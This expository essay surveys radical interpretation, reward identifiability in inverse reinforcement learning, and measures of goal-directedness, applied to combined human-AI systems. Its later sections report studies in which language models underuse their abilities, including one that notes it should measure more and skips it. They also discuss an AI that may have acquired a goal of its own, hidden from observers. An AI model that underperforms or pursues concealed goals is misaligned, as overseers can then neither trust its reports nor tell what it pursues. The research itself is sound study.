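Suppose Karl has a credence of 0.5 that the path is clear, which has a value of 1, and a credence of 0.5 that it is icy, which has a value of −1. If *k* = 0.5, his new credence that the path is clear is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and his new credence that it is icy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The value of a clear path is still 1, since 1 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, but the value of an icy one becomes −1 × 1.5 / 0.5 = −3. On this new interpretation, Karl is more confident that the path is clear and dreads ice more. The average value is still 0, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. On both interpretations, he prefers learning that the path is clear to learning nothing, and prefers learning nothing to learning that it is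 icy.

The order stays the same in general because, for any propositions *X* and *Y*,

*V'*(*X*) − *V'*(*Y*) = (1 + *k*)(*V*(*X*) − *V*(*Y*)) / ((1 + *kV*(*X*))(1 + *kV*(*Y*))).

Everything on the right except *V*(*X*) − *V*(*Y*) is positive, so *X* has a higher new value than *Y* exactly when it had a higher old value. The transformation preserves the product of credence and value, apart from a change of scale. In the example, the products go from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.75 and −0.75.

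The transformation can also reverse which of two things Karl thinks is more likely. Suppose the path might be clear, wet or icy, and *k* is again 0.5:

| Path | Old credence | Old value | New credence | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Wet | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Icy | 0.3 | −1 | 0.15 | −3 |

Karl originally thought the path was more likely to be wet than clear, and now he thinks the opposite. Yet he still ranks all the possibilities, and all combinations of them, in the same order. For example, the value of learning that the path is either clear or wet rises from about 0.43 to about 0.53, but it stays between the values of "clear" and "wet".

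This is a real disagreement about what Karl believes, unlike a switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the example with two possibilities, *k* can be anything between −1 and 1, so Karl's preferences are compatible with any credence between 0 and 1 that the path is clear. At *k* = 0.9, he is 95% sure that it is clear and gives ice a value of −19. If things could be good or bad for him without limit, *k* would have to be 0 and the interpretation would be unique, but it is doubtful that anyone's preferences are like that.

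### Can a better theory remove the slack?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that every existing theorem of this kind either leaves the interpretation underdetermined, fails to apply to ordinary people, or needs information that an interpreter can't get from the physical facts.

Jeffrey's theory leaves the interpretation underdetermined, for the reasons just given. Savage's theory avoids this problem but doesn't apply to ordinary people, who have no preferences about many of the impossible acts it requires. Later work has reduced the requirement to two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think this is still too many. For someone who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, there would have to be an act that produced the same outcome whether the meteorite struck or humanity survived for another 200,000 years.

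Other theorists have added information to Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla thinks more likely. These facts single out one set of credences, but they are part of what the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditionals, such as whether Karla would rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken or that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can let Karla choose between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice of meals would reveal which of the two conditionals she prefers.

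Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume there is a fact about what Karla believes, so they take the trilemma to show that this kind of interpretation fails. Someone who thinks the best interpretations determine what she believes could accept the same mathematics and conclude that her beliefs are indeterminate. Lewis accepted only a little indeterminacy, such as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He would have said of anything more drastic that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

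The best reply on Lewis's behalf is that he never relied on representation theorems. Elliott argues that Karl's preferences need only be consistent with decision theory, and needn't satisfy the much stronger axioms that the theorems require. For Lewis, beliefs and desires are inner states that help to cause behaviour. An interpreter can identify Karl's evidence, preferences and beliefs together, from the roles that such states typically play in creatures of his kind, and doesn't have to discover them one after another in that order. For example, a state that round objects typically cause is a good candidate for an experience of something round, but a weaker one if it doesn't produce the appropriate beliefs and actions.

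This reply works better against the complaints about ordinary people and inaccessible information than against the one about underdetermination. Lewis expected fit to underdetermine interpretation "very badly" and relied on constraints on eligibility to narrow the interpretations further, but, as Elliott acknowledges, Lewis only sketched those constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that one of them, a preference for natural properties over gerrymandered ones like "grue", can't be used to choose between rival sets of credences, because the sets can be equally natural, just as a credence of 0.75 is no more natural than one of 0.5.

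Lewis's appeal to Karl's kind also raises a difficulty for combined human-AI systems. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had originally stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", which would have been right only if Karl were a unique being. A person belongs to a kind with billions of members, and an AI model may have many copies. But a particular way of combining a person with a model might be new, and then there would be no typical members of the system's kind to compare it with.

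### Goals from the human, beliefs from the AI

Lewis and the philosophers who discuss his project write about single agents, so applying their results to a combined human-AI system is an extension of their work. The results bear directly on the common view that the human in such a system supplies the goals and the AI supplies the beliefs. If this view were right, the human would stay in charge no matter how much better informed the AI became.

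Suppose the person with the brain implant uses it to steer a wheelchair and faces Karl's choice between the path and the road. An AI estimates the risk of ice, and she determines how much a fall matters. The wheelchair takes the road. The AI's credence in ice might be 0.2 and she might regard a fall as 9 times as bad as a needlessly long journey, or its credence might be 0.6 and she might regard a fall as 1.5 times as bad. The sums are the same as Karl's, so the wheelchair will take the same route on either interpretation, whatever new evidence about ice comes in.

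The difference matters a great deal to her. Suppose the true risk of ice is 0.2 and she regards a fall as 1.5 times as bad as a long journey. By her values, the wheelchair should take the path, which has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the road. If the AI's credence in ice is 0.6, the wheelchair takes the road instead. An observer who assumed that the AI's beliefs were accurate would infer that she was far more afraid of falling than she is, and would attribute the choice to her when the AI's exaggeration of the risk had produced it.

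Exchanging one component for another provides more evidence, but not enough to determine the person's desires or the AI's beliefs. Suppose a second person uses the same wheelchair, and her routes show that she minds falls a third as much as the first person does. If the AI's credence in ice is 0.2, falls are 9 times as bad as a long journey for the first person and 3 times as bad for the second. If it is 0.6, falls are 1.5 times as bad for the first and half as bad for the second. Both interpretations fit every route, so the exchange shows how the two people compare but not how much either of them minds falling. Exchanging the AI for another model has the same limitation, since it shows only how the two models' odds of ice compare. Elliott considers a similar test for a single agent, based on how Karl's beliefs would combine with different desires. It rules out some, but not all, of the rivals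 in Lewis's argument.

Joint choices alone therefore can't confirm that the human supplies the goals and the AI only the beliefs. Bets on ice would help, but only if we assume that winnings matter equally on icy and ice-free nights. That assumption is reasonable for most people, and an interpreter who makes it relies on something like Lewis's eligibility. It is less clear what to assume about an AI whose training may have rewarded avoiding accidents rather than estimating risks correctly. Such an AI might act as if ice were likely because it believes so or because it has acquired a goal of its own, and the wheelchair would take the same road in either case.

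## Why complete knowledge of behaviour leaves the goal open

Someone who watches the wheelchair sees only the routes it takes. An observer who knew its complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, could predict every move. But without assumptions about the environment and how the system turns goals into actions, almost any goal would fit that policy. If both are known, the observer can sometimes narrow the candidates to one.

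### Inferring a reward from a policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward function and a computer searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

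The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state. It also has a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives n steps later counts γⁿ times as much. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything. Under that reward, every policy scores 0, so whatever the cursor does is optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than all others removes only the zero reward itself and leaves others that are arbitrarily close to it, as the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains.

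Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. But nothing in the behaviour shows that the system's real reward has a wide margin. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe a more recent approach, which is to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour and put off choosing between them.

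### Rewards that look different but recommend the same actions

Some of the rewards that fit a policy differ only in scale, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. Others look like quite different goals. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a way of producing these called *potential shaping*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it as assigning any number Φ(*s*) to each state *s*, with 0 for states that end the process, then adding γΦ(*s'*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s'*. This doesn't change which policies are optimal.

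For example, suppose the cursor has five possible positions in a row: the left target, halfway left, the middle, halfway right and the right target. It starts in the middle, has to move one place at each step, and stops when it reaches a target. Reaching the left target earns 10 and reaching the right one earns 6. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 20 for the halfway-right position and 0 for the others. The rewards are:

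| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Middle to halfway left | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway left to left target | 10 | 10 |
| Middle to halfway right | 0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Halfway right to right target | 6 | 6 − 20 = −14 |
| Halfway right to middle | 0 | −20 |

Going straight to the left target is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on both versions. Going straight to the right target is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on the original version and 18 − 0.9 × 14 = 5.4 on the shaped one. Stepping right and coming back gains nothing on the shaped version, because 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0. The cursor should therefore go left on both versions. In general, a state's potential adds value when the cursor arrives and subtracts the same value when it leaves. Every route from a given starting state *s* therefore changes in value by the same amount, −Φ(*s*), and the best route stays the same.

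In the original version, the system values the right target, but less than the left one. In the shaped version, it places a high value on being halfway to the right target and a strongly negative value on reaching it. A follower of Davidson might say that these are two scales for measuring one goal, since both match every choice the system makes.

But the two versions imply different behaviour for a less patient system with the same reward. If γ falls to 0.5 and the rewards in the table stay as they are, the original version gives 5 for going left and 3 for going right. The shaped version gives 5 for going left and 18 − 0.5 × 14 = 11 for going right, so the cursor should go right. Knowing the patient system's complete policy doesn't tell us which would happen, because a less patient system would have a different policy.

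### When the ambiguity matters

Whether such an ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. Under a test proposed by Skalse and colleagues, a source of data is good enough for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer in that use. The cursor's policy passes this test if the observer wants to know the best route for the patient system, but fails if the observer wants to predict the impatient system.

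How much a policy reveals also depends on how the system chooses. Suppose a system faces a single choice between going left, going right and staying put. If it always picks the best option and goes left, we can't tell whether it would rather go right or stay put. A system that sometimes picks worse options reveals more. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, small mistakes are more common than large ones, according to a fixed formula. On one setting of the formula, a system that chooses left over right 73% of the time values left 1 unit more than right, and one that does so 88% of the time values it 2 units more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational policy rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

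If the environment changes, this guarantee disappears. Suppose the decoder is noisy, so that when the system tries to step left, the cursor moves left with probability 0.8 and slips right with probability 0.2. Consider two rewards for a single step:

| Reward | Cursor moves left | Cursor slips right | Average for trying to step left | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
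| Second | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both rewards favour trying to step left by the same amount, so no policy could distinguish them. Suppose engineers then improve the decoder so that the cursor never slips. Stepping left is now worth 1 under the first reward, so the system should still do it, but it is worth 0 under the second, so the system should stay put. An observer who had settled on the wrong reward would have correctly predicted all of the system's behaviour until the upgrade.

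Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny change in the environment or the discount factor can leave some of the rewards that fit the old policy as far apart as their measure of distance allows. This is a worst-case result, and many pairs of rewards would still agree. The result about environments also assumes that the reward can depend on where a step ends up, as both rewards in the table do.

### Using a second environment to find the reward

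If rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment produce different behaviour in another, an observer who sees the system in both can rule some of them out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

The analysis assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, that the observer knows the size of this bonus, and that the reward depends only on the state and the action. It first shows how much of the reward function a single policy leaves undetermined. With 10 cursor positions and 4 possible moves, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities at each position must add up to 1. The remaining 10 correspond to the value of being at each position,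 counting all future rewards. The observer can choose these 10 values freely, and for every choice exactly one reward function explains the policy.

A move may be attractive because it brings reward immediately or because of where it leads, and a single policy does not show how much each reason contributes. Changing the discount factor alters how much future reward counts, and changing the environment alters where moves lead. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents have the same reward but sufficiently different discount factors or environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour. In the five-position example, observing the impatient system as well as the patient one would show whether the original or the shaped reward was correct.

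This is the strongest argument that behaviour can determine a goal, but it requires the reward to stay the same while something else changes. Improving the decoder wouldn't always meet this condition. If the reward depends on where the cursor ends up, the average reward for trying to step left changes when the cursor stops slipping, as in the table above. Changing only the discount factor would avoid this problem, but nobody can simply adjust a person's patience.

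Cao and colleagues wrote about single agents, and their theorem is harder to apply to a composite system. If the signal becomes noisier, the person may leave more of the steering to the assistant, so the pair might act on one reward in the first environment and another in the second. The theorem allows for the possibility that no single reward fits both policies. An experimenter who got that result would learn that the composite isn't a single agent of the assumed kind with one fixed reward.

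### Planners and rewards

All these results assume that the observer knows the rule by which the system turns its reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann-rational model still recovers the right ranking of policies if the observer misjudges how noisy the choices are, but that it doesn't tolerate any other mistake about the rule. People don't follow the Boltzmann-rational model exactly, since they procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks in systematic ways.

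Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the observer must also infer the rule. They call this rule a *planner*. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy.

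Any reward can therefore explain any policy. A planner that ignores its reward and always returns the observed policy will produce the same behaviour whether it is paired with a reward that favours left targets, one that penalises them or one for collecting stamps. Whatever someone did to help the agent, there would be a reward consistent with the evidence under which the resulting loss was at least half the worst possible loss.

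Suppose the decoded signal can point strongly left, strongly right or weakly right. The cursor goes left, right and left respectively. Here are three explanations, with the rewards that each assigns to going left and going right:

| Signal | Cursor goes | Rational planner: left, right | Anti-rational planner: left, right | Indifferent planner: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly left | left | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
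| Strongly right | right | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Weakly right | left | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The rational planner picks the move with the higher reward, so the system achieves its goal every time. The anti-rational planner picks the move with the lower reward, so the system has the opposite goal and fails every time. The indifferent planner makes these three moves whatever the reward is, so the system has no goal.

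Most people would give a fourth explanation, that the system tries to go where the signal points but misreads weak signals. On that view the last move was a mistake, whereas on the rational planner's version it was what the system wanted.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued that preferring simplicity in this sense favours the wrong explanations.

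The argument has two steps. First, if a planner and a reward explain a policy, running the planner on the reward computes that policy, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the program for the policy alone. Second, each explanation in the table needs only the policy and a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else". These explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

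A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably has to be longer, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy alone is unlikely to determine them. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture, and it may not hold for a system as simple as the three-signal cursor, whose mistakes can be described briefly as "misreads weak signals".

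Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it does anything else, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. So even if the sensible explanation of the cursor were the shortest, there would be another of almost the same length in which the system is trying to avoid the place where the signal points.

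These comparisons depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, take little space, as they do in ordinary programming languages.

Observing behaviour in more environments wouldn't help either, because an anti-rational planner can be anti-rational in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer needs a *normative assumption*, meaning one that concerns what counts as rational or as a plausible goal and that no observation of behaviour could establish. They infer that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong.

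Dennett's intentional stance includes the assumption that the system is rational. This rules out the anti-rational planner. It also rules out the indifferent planner as an account of the system's goals, because on that account the system has none. An interpretationist can therefore say that the strangest results aren't interpretations at all. But if we assume that the system is perfectly rational, we have to say that it wanted to go left when the signal was weakly right. If we allow some mistakes, we have to decide which moves were mistakes, and we can't determine that from the policy.

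Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring one human's preferences, but the same problem arises for a combined human-AI system. Whether the assistant's last move was an error depends on whose goal governs the system, which is often what is in dispute.

### Teleo-environments

An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning normally knows the agent's environment. But an agent acts on what it believes about its environment, and different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour, as they did for Karl on the icy path. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, therefore treat the environment as part of the interpretation. Dennett inspired their approach, but they don't claim to have formalised everything he meant.

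In McGregor and colleagues' framework, a system receives a sensor reading and produces an action at each step. To interpret the system, an observer describes an imaginary environment that receives the actions and produces the sensor readings. At each step, this environment also produces a signal for success or failure, which the system can't see. The environment and signal together form a *teleo-environment*, which represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it is supposedly trying to achieve. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would be more likely than the system's to succeed at least once in that environment.

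Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. In an environment where success comes on the first step whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, just as it is when the reward is always zero.

McGregor and colleagues also proved a uniqueness theorem. Every deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. So there is a description of beliefs and goals from which someone could work out exactly what the system will do. The theorem doesn't imply that someone could work out the system's beliefs and goals from what it does. The companion paper with the proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), notes that a given deterministic policy is generally the only optimal one for many different teleo-environments.

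Suppose a cursor makes one move, pressing "left" when the signal points left and "right" when it points right. On one interpretation, it believes its controls work normally and is trying to reach the target the signal points to. On another, it believes its controls are reversed and is trying to reach the opposite target. The same policy is uniquely best under both interpretations. Any deterministic system can also be interpreted as believing that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would often be a useful explanation. They acknowledge that their framework can't yet show which interpretations are better, but they regard the variety as a strength because it reflects the observer's freedom in taking the intentional stance.

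A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal if nothing limits the system's abilities. Suppose a cursor steps left with probability 0.8, steps right with probability 0.15 and stays still with probability 0.05. If this mixture is optimal, then always stepping left, always stepping right and always staying still must each be just as good. A description of the goal can then be consistent with the cursor's behaviour but can't explain these probabilities.

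Limited memory can change this. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether she has already passed the first. If she always turns off, she leaves at the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. Her best policy is to turn off with probability ½ at each exit, which gives her a ¼ chance of success. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that a random policy can be uniquely optimal among the policies a forgetful system could follow. They suspect that such limits may also help separate good interpretations from useless ones.

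We cannot narrow the choice for a system without such limits by requiring its supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new information. McGregor and colleagues proved that every permissible interpretation of such a system can be updated into another permissible one, so the requirement rules out none of the interpretations that were permissible at the start.

Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. After the first step, there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success. Otherwise, action B would bring its first. The system can't tell which has happened, but it should choose B, because its choice matters only if it hasn't succeeded yet. An observer who interprets the system from that point on, ignoring the past, can therefore treat it as sure that it hasn't succeeded, even though it probably has. The observer can avoid this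 odd result of the update by starting from an interpretation on which success can come only once. Updating on the system's own actions and sensor readings is then enough to make B the best choice.

### Goals that produce the same behaviour

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a robot that assists a person without knowing her goal. The paper puts two goals in the same group if she would act the same way on both in every situation that could actually come up. An observer can learn from what happens which group her goal belongs to, but never which goal within that group she has.

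Suppose the person with the implant has one of a hundred equally likely reasons for moving the cursor. Fifty would lead her to aim for the left target, perhaps to call a nurse or turn on a light, and the other fifty would lead her to aim for the right one. Identifying her reason takes about 6.6 bits of information. The cursor's movement provides at most one bit, however accurate it is, so at least 5.6 bits of uncertainty remain.

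This uncertainty is harmless if we only want to know whether the cursor goes where the person wants. It matters if someone adds a third target that only turns on the light, because two goals that had belonged to the same group could then lead to different actions. An observer who knew what the person would do with three targets could have told these goals apart beforehand, but only by assuming that she would choose the target that best served her goal.

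Even when outcomes reveal the person's goal, they don't show that she gets what she wants. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has one of two equally likely goals, and the interface delivers the intended one 90% of the time. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about her goal. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal produces the outcome meant for the other, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants. So an observer who finds that the cursor's destination depends closely on what the person wants can't yet conclude that her goal governs the composite. The observer also has to know which destination she wanted, and can't learn that from the cursor's movements alone.

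## What measures of goal-directedness do and do not measure

Because a system's behaviour is consistent with so many goals, some researchers start with a particular goal and measure how well it predicts what the system does. The result is a score for the system's *goal-directedness*. If the cursor composite scored highly for reaching the target the person wants, that might confirm that her goal governs, depending on how the score works.

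### Comparing a goal with random guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's test of predictive success into a formula. The observer names a utility function but doesn't assume that the system is good at maximising it. For each average utility the system could achieve, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from complete success, through random choice, to complete failure. The observer picks the one that best predicts the system's choices, then subtracts what random guessing would score. MacDermott and colleagues call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), because entropy is a measure of randomness. For a policy π and a utility function *U*,

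- MEG = max over π' of E[Σ (ln π'(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))]

Here π' is one of the predicting policies, *d* is the system's choice in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of options. Σ is the sum over decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the cursor goes left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27, and the observer names the goal "go left". The best predicting policy also goes left with probability 0.73. Its average log probability for the cursor's move is 0.73 × ln 0.73 + 0.27 × ln 0.27 = −0.58. A coin toss gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.11 nats. A cursor that always went left would score 0.69, and one that went left half the time would score 0.

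MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the cursor went left 73 times in 100 moves, the evidence would be 11 nats, meaning that those moves were about 60,000 times as probable under the goal-based policy as under coin tosses. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task lets more evidence build up.

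Any other goal that ranks left above right also scores 0.11, whether the left target is worth 10 instead of 1 or the person wants it only because it calls a nurse. The observer adjusts the assumed noise level to suit each goal, so a system that cares a great deal but chooses carelessly gets the same score as one that cares a little and chooses carefully.

More surprisingly, "go right" also scores 0.11, because a system that fails to go right 73% of the time is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be negative when a system does worse than chance, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. With that version, rewiring an interface to do the opposite of what the person wants wouldn't lower the score for her goal.

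A system always scores 0 for a goal that its choices can't affect. The cursor can't be goal-directed towards sunny weather, even if it happens to go left on every sunny day.

### Which goals tie

The score depends on which variables the observer considers. Suppose the person wants the left target in half the attempts and the right target in the other half, and the cursor always goes where she wants. An observer who considers only where the cursor ends up finds a score of 0 for every goal, since the cursor goes each way equally often. If the observer also records which target the person intended, the goal "reach what the user intends" scores 0.69.

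Suppose the cursor reaches the user's intended target in 90% of attempts, and the assistant predicts her intention correctly every time. "Reach what the user intends" and "reach what the assistant predicts" both score 0.37, because both goals specify the same target in every attempt. More attempts of this kind would never separate the scores. If the assistant were right only 90% of the time and the cursor always followed its prediction, the user's intention would score 0.37 and the prediction would score 0.69. The better the assistant predicts what the user wants, the harder it is to tell these goals apart.

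An observer with no particular goal in mind can search many utility functions for the one with the highest score, but that function may not describe the system's goal. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a small simulated world with a cliff along one edge. They calculated the best policy for reaching a goal region as they widened it from one square to four. The score for reaching the region fell as it grew, because success became weaker evidence of trying. But the highest score for any goal stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest squares in the region, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

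The same thing could happen with the cursor. Suppose three of its four targets bring water, tea and juice, and the fourth turns on a light. The person would be happy with any drink, but the cursor always goes to water because it is closest. "Get water" scores ln 4 = 1.39 nats, while "get a drink" scores only ln(4/3) = 0.29 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, then some goal about the step scores at least as highly as any goal about the outcome. So when the person moves the cursor to call a nurse, some goal about the cursor's position scores at least as highly as any goal about the nurse. This is a problem when asking whose goal governs the system, because the person may care about the nurse while the assistant's training concerned only the cursor.

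### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Beating random guesses is a weak test of goal-directedness, since a simple mechanism without goals can pass it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* chooses actions to achieve a goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each explanation, calculates how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and updates using Bayes's rule.

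Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and to whatever was in front of it. The results imply these odds:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
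| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip was better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it was longer and harder for a simple device to produce by accident. The method is limited because it gives the observer only two explanations to choose from. Neither fitted the random path well, but the observer still assigned the device a probability of 0.92.

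In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have classified it as a device. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, their analysis overwhelmingly favoured the agent explanation. They tested single systems, but a composite could produce the same reversal. If a cursor sometimes followed the person's goal and sometimes the assistant's, an observer might classify it as a device when assuming one fixed goal, but as an agent when allowing goals to switch.

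The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If a device can be any computer program, some devices plan their way to a goal, and the agent explanation can be better by at most the length of the planner's code. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the result a subjective probability.

### Comparing performance with ability

A system may do badly because it lacks ability, not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a measure that takes ability into account:

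- goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm if it used all its abilities, and it reaches 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A weaker model that reached 15.5 cm, the most it could manage, would score 1.

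Everitt and colleagues estimated full ability by splitting tasks into parts and testing each part separately. They used a text-based world called Blocksworld, with three to five blocks whose heights the model could measure any number of times, but with noise. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In another, with the heights known, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required it to build those towers while some of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The last task combined all these demands.

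Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since surpassed by newer ones. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have fallen slightly short only on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, output a note that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap between its abilities and its use of them, but didn't close it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait.

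The score measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to be brief, so a model that skips measurements could be pursuing brevity instead of slacking. A composite's low score on the person's goal would be ambiguous in the same way.

False beliefs can also look like a lack of effort. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, find its way through mazes. It chose the best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. But the researchers also decoded a map of the maze from the model's internal states, and on average 57.9% of its mistakes would have been good moves if that map had been accurate.

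Other mistakes looked more like the pursuit of a different goal. When the maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model could equally be described as having one goal and a distraction, or as having two goals of unequal strength.

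### Whether the score is a fact about the system

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections adapt MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse looking for cheese.

If someone removes the cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that searches carefully does no better than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that both mice score 0, but object that 0 is also the highest score available, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. This is a problem only if a score of 0 means that a mouse doesn't want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A person whose cursor has been disconnected still wants to reach the left target, even though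 nothing she does will affect the score.

The objection about how finely to describe goals is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow? Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. Further tests, such as offering the mouse a different cheese, can settle particular cases, but there is always another detail to ask about. Choosing the description with the highest score doesn't solve the problem, because it can favour one that is too narrow, as in the example of water and drinks.

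Rajcic and Søgaard's other main example has two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, so a causal diagram of the situation contains a loop, which the models behind MEG don't allow. Game theory can handle such loops, but the observer must assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

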